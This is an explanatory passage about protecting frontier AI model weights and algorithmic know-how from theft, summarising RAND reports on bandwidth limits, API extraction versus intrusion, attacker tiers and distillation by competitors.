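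According to RAND, the weights of the leading models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Copying one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but it would take about three months if the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. A commercial model has to stay online to answer customers, however, so the developer can't isolate it completely. RAND also points out that most people who work with the weights don't need to read the whole file, and recommends interfaces that let them use the weights but not copy them.

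An attacker who uses the API doesn't need to break in, and the provider can't block all queries without closing its service. But no known attack through the API recovers more than W, so intrusion is the more realistic way to obtain a complete model, although it may require much greater skill and resources. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the RAND report, which the security company's chief executive co-wrote, and lists 38 distinct ways to attack. The report estimates which of them are feasible for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and sets out five levels of security.

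Competitors who only want a model's abilities may not need its weights. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude seem to want only its abilities.

A competitor might also want to know how the developer built the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create or improve them. Such techniques are valuable because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance, which halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But much of this knowledge exists in code, documents and conversations, so someone who obtained every weight might be able to run and modify the model without knowing how to train its successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this knowledge harder to protect than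 weights, which a developer can keep on a few secured servers.
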